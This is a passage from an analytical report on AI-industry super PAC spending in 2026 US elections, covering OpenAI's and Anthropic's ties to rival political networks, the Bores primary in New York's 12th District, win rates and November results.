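OpenAI's claim about money appears to be right. Leading the Future also denies receiving anything from OpenAI, and the known gifts came from the Brockmans. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) seems to contradict the claim, because it lists $5,000 "from Anthropic rival OpenAI" among donations to Public First. But an employee probably gave that money, since federal filings list individual donors' employers.

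OpenAI's statement did not mention how Leading the Future began. OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among those who advised on creating the group, its affiliated super PACs and Build American AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. People in AI policy circles also believe he picked Vlasto as co-leader, and neither organization denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI said Lehane was not currently involved.

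Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, gave Transformer a different account of OpenAI's role. In May he named the company as one of four entities funding his project, and he later said that "the corporate funders all have a say". He may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman. Even so, his account suggests that someone inside the network distinguished between the two less sharply than OpenAI does.

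The network's positions then moved toward OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 on May 28, about two weeks after OpenAI did and one day after the bill passed, although Gizmodo reported that the group still had doubts about the audit requirement. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act soon afterward. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both bills, so the network was moving away from the usual position of its two largest donors. This shift is consistent with OpenAI having influence, but Leading the Future also had its own reason to praise the RAISE Act, because it was spending millions to defeat one of the act's sponsors.

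OpenAI employees objected to the connection, and their pressure had some effect. They questioned Lehane at a tense meeting in May, before the company published its statement. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the conflict using internal Slack messages. By October 1, Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

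OpenAI can fairly say that it did not fund Leading the Future, although the company had some connection to the group's origins. Brockman has much the same commercial interest in AI rules whether he donates in his own name or OpenAI's, and a legislator whom the group attacks is unlikely to care about the difference.

### Whether Anthropic's grants free money for campaigns

Anthropic gave company money to the other side. In February it donated $20 million to Public First Action to support transparency rules, export controls and a federal framework (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic wrote that both donations were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" (Anthropic, 2026).

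Public First Action also funds campaigns, and sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It had raised more than $80 million by June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Donations from sources other than Anthropic could therefore have covered the full amount it sent to the PAC.

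A grant restricted to policy advertisements can still increase election spending. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on policy advertisements and half on elections. A company then gives it $10 million for policy advertisements only. If the nonprofit uses the grant for the advertisements it had already planned, it can spend all $20 million of its other money on elections. This doubles its election spending, although none of the company's money is spent on elections. The grant's terms also allow the nonprofit to buy additional policy advertisements instead, which would leave its election spending at $10 million.

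The grants may also allow more election spending. Under tax law, a 501(c)(4) may not make elections its primary activity, which lawyers often interpret as keeping election spending below half of the total. Each dollar it spends on public education therefore lets it spend almost another dollar from other donors on elections. Anthropic's $40 million could allow almost $40 million in such spending.

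The grants probably freed some money for campaigns, though it is impossible to say how much without knowing what Public First Action would have spent on education anyway. In July, the month of Anthropic's second grant, Public First Action announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress. Its three super PACs had begun the month with only about $2 million between them. The timing suggests a connection, but Public First Action had plenty of other money by then and may have been able to afford the campaign without Anthropic.

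Personal donations from Anthropic's staff had a more direct effect. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC in May, and the Washington Examiner found that five other employees together gave more than $2 million. The PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter and passed $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC that was spending heavily on one congressional primary in Manhattan.

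Anthropic's statement accurately describes the terms of its grants, but the company is more closely tied to election spending than those terms imply. Its corporate money supports the organization that runs the super PACs, while OpenAI as a company gave nothing to Leading the Future. The Brockmans, however, gave 25 times as much as Amodei. Anthropic disclosed its grants voluntarily, but Public First Action keeps its other donors secret. That secrecy is awkward for a network that campaigns for transparency, because the nonprofit supplied about three-quarters of the money that Jobs and Democracy PAC received from within the network that quarter.

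### New York's 12th District

The two networks fought their largest battle over Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district so heavily Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026 was almost certain to take the seat. CNBC reported that Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stronger version of the act than New York adopted.

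Press accounts put the AI money in the race anywhere from $21 million to $27 million, mostly because they count different groups.

| Spending | Amount | In the $21.3 million total? | In the $27 million total? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future, against Bores | About $8.1 million | Yes | Yes |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores | About $13 million | Yes | Yes |
| Guardrails Alliance, for Bores | $285,000 | No | Yes |
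| Other AI safety money, for Bores | Between $5 million and $6 million | No | Yes |

Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two main networks, while the $27 million in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes all the AI safety groups. The breakdown above follows Jenkins, who used data from Tech Influence Watch, a project of the writer Molly White. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives about $15 million for Public First, some $2 million more than Jenkins. The published totals do not explain the difference.

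Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, another state Assembly member, who won with 39 percent of the vote. AI safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what AI groups spent against him, so being outspent by Leading the Future does not explain his loss. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, provided $10 million in support for Lasher. His money and the spending against Bores totaled about $18 million, nearly as much as the safety groups spent.

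Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI was not a top priority for voters. His association had taken a side in the dispute by asking Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, but a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people supports his claim, ranking AI 29th of 39 issues. Rogelberg also reported that observers had expected Lasher to win. In such a close race, either the $8 million of attacks or Bloomberg's money could still have changed the result.

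Even if Leading the Future caused Bores's defeat, it gained little in policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." After winning, he also promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

The networks may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about winning this seat. Before the vote, White argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side could use the result to send a message. The message turned out to be ambiguous, because a legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI safety bill could conclude that it would attract either $8 million in attacks or $19 million in support. Bores told the Intercept that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of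 AI".

### Why 25 primary wins prove little

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost. A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by picking candidates who were going to win anyway.

Even without Leading the Future's spending, the 26 candidates whose primaries were over would have won an average of about 24.5 primaries if 24 of them each had a 98 percent chance of winning and the other two each had a 50 percent chance (24 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.5). These odds are invented, but Kovacevich said that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win. Most of the seats were also safe for one party in November, so many of the candidates who won their primaries were almost certain to reach Congress.

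Fairshake's record in 2026 shows how much easy races can inflate a success rate. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the super PAC won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its success rate was therefore 91 percent overall but 56 percent in the races where money might have mattered. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates.

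Leading the Future's results in harder primaries were less consistent. It spent over $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won a primary for an open seat in Illinois, and $1.4 million on Jackson, according to Common Dreams. Crypto and pro-Israel groups also helped Bean, so her victory is not clear evidence that Leading the Future's spending worked either. The same caution applies to Public First's record. By July, its candidates had won 10 of 11 races, and the only one to lose was Bores, on whom it had spent the most.

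Backing likely winners can still be worthwhile for a donor, because a member of Congress who receives help in an easy race may be more willing to take a meeting or return a call. A count of election victories can't measure that gain in access.

### The November results

Leading the Future made its biggest bet on a competitive general election in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan put the spending by two of Leading the Future's super PACs at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money through the primary runoff and the general election.

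| Race | AI group's spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |
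| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group allied with Leading the Future. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Marques, whom it had helped in his primary, lost too. Party affiliation explains these results better than AI policy does. Democrats won both chambers, and most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network had backed them, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

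All 11 candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, lost, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). That was the best record of the year, ahead of Leading the Future's, but it is less impressive because the national swing favored groups that opposed Republicans such as Buckhout.

AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, by Tech Influence Watch's count. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, gives a total of $72.3 million as of November 6, with $27.9 million from groups favoring lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups favoring safety rules. The groups favoring safety rules spent more, although Leading the Future had reported having far more in the bank that summer.

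Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and chose to leave just over $20 million unspent. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centers. That is plausible, since voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. But Leading the Future may also have been saving money for later fights.

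Voters who oppose data centers do not necessarily support frontier safety laws. An NBC exit poll reported by Gage found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The apparent conflict with the Blue Rose survey may arise because the exit poll combined AI and data centers in one question. Voters worried about their electricity bills might have answered yes without having any opinion on audits or incident reports.

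In October, a month before the election, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan reported. The conservative site Townhall treated the remark as an admission in Charles (2026), *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. The remark was also convenient for Altman because it distanced OpenAI from a group that many of its employees disliked. Still, the November results and the Bores race give little reason to disagree with him about whether the money helped win elections.

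### State contests

The networks spent less on state races, but in Florida they supported the same candidate for governor. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Representative Byron Donalds, a Republican, and Public First ran advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws. It is very unlikely that both were right about what he would do, and at least one was probably trying to stay on good terms with the favorite.

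Donalds did not act as if Leading the Future controlled him. According to Jenkins, he announced a federal bill to regulate data centers and signaled support for an AI "bill of rights" that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had failed to get passed.

Leading the Future also spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas. It endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in eight states. Its spokesman told Jenkins that AI policy belonged at the federal level. A group with that view still has reason to care about state elections until Congress passes a law, because a friendly governor can veto a state bill or ask for a weaker one.

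### Whether legislators changed course

Evidence that the spending frightened legislators would be hard to find, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. The most suggestive case is Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act in December 2025, weeks after Leading the Future announced that it would target Bores, but she had other reasons to change the bill. None of the accounts of the 2026 campaign identifies a legislator who dropped a bill or switched a vote because of the money.

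There was little sign that super PAC spending deterred state legislators from regulating AI. The Illinois House voted 110–0 for mandatory audits in May 2026, while Leading the Future was spending millions against Bores, and California legislators approved four more AI bills that summer. Carson told CNBC that he had also seen more AI bills and more discussion of them in Washington, especially as concern grew about powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

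Candidates did change how they campaigned. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, mostly from Democrats and their allies. It had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The count covers many subjects besides AI, including tax breaks and data centers, so it overstates interest in rules for frontier AI. But in one of the advertisements, Buckhout's opponents in North Carolina attacked her for having the support of Leading the Future, an AI super PAC that had spent half a million dollars to help her win her primary.
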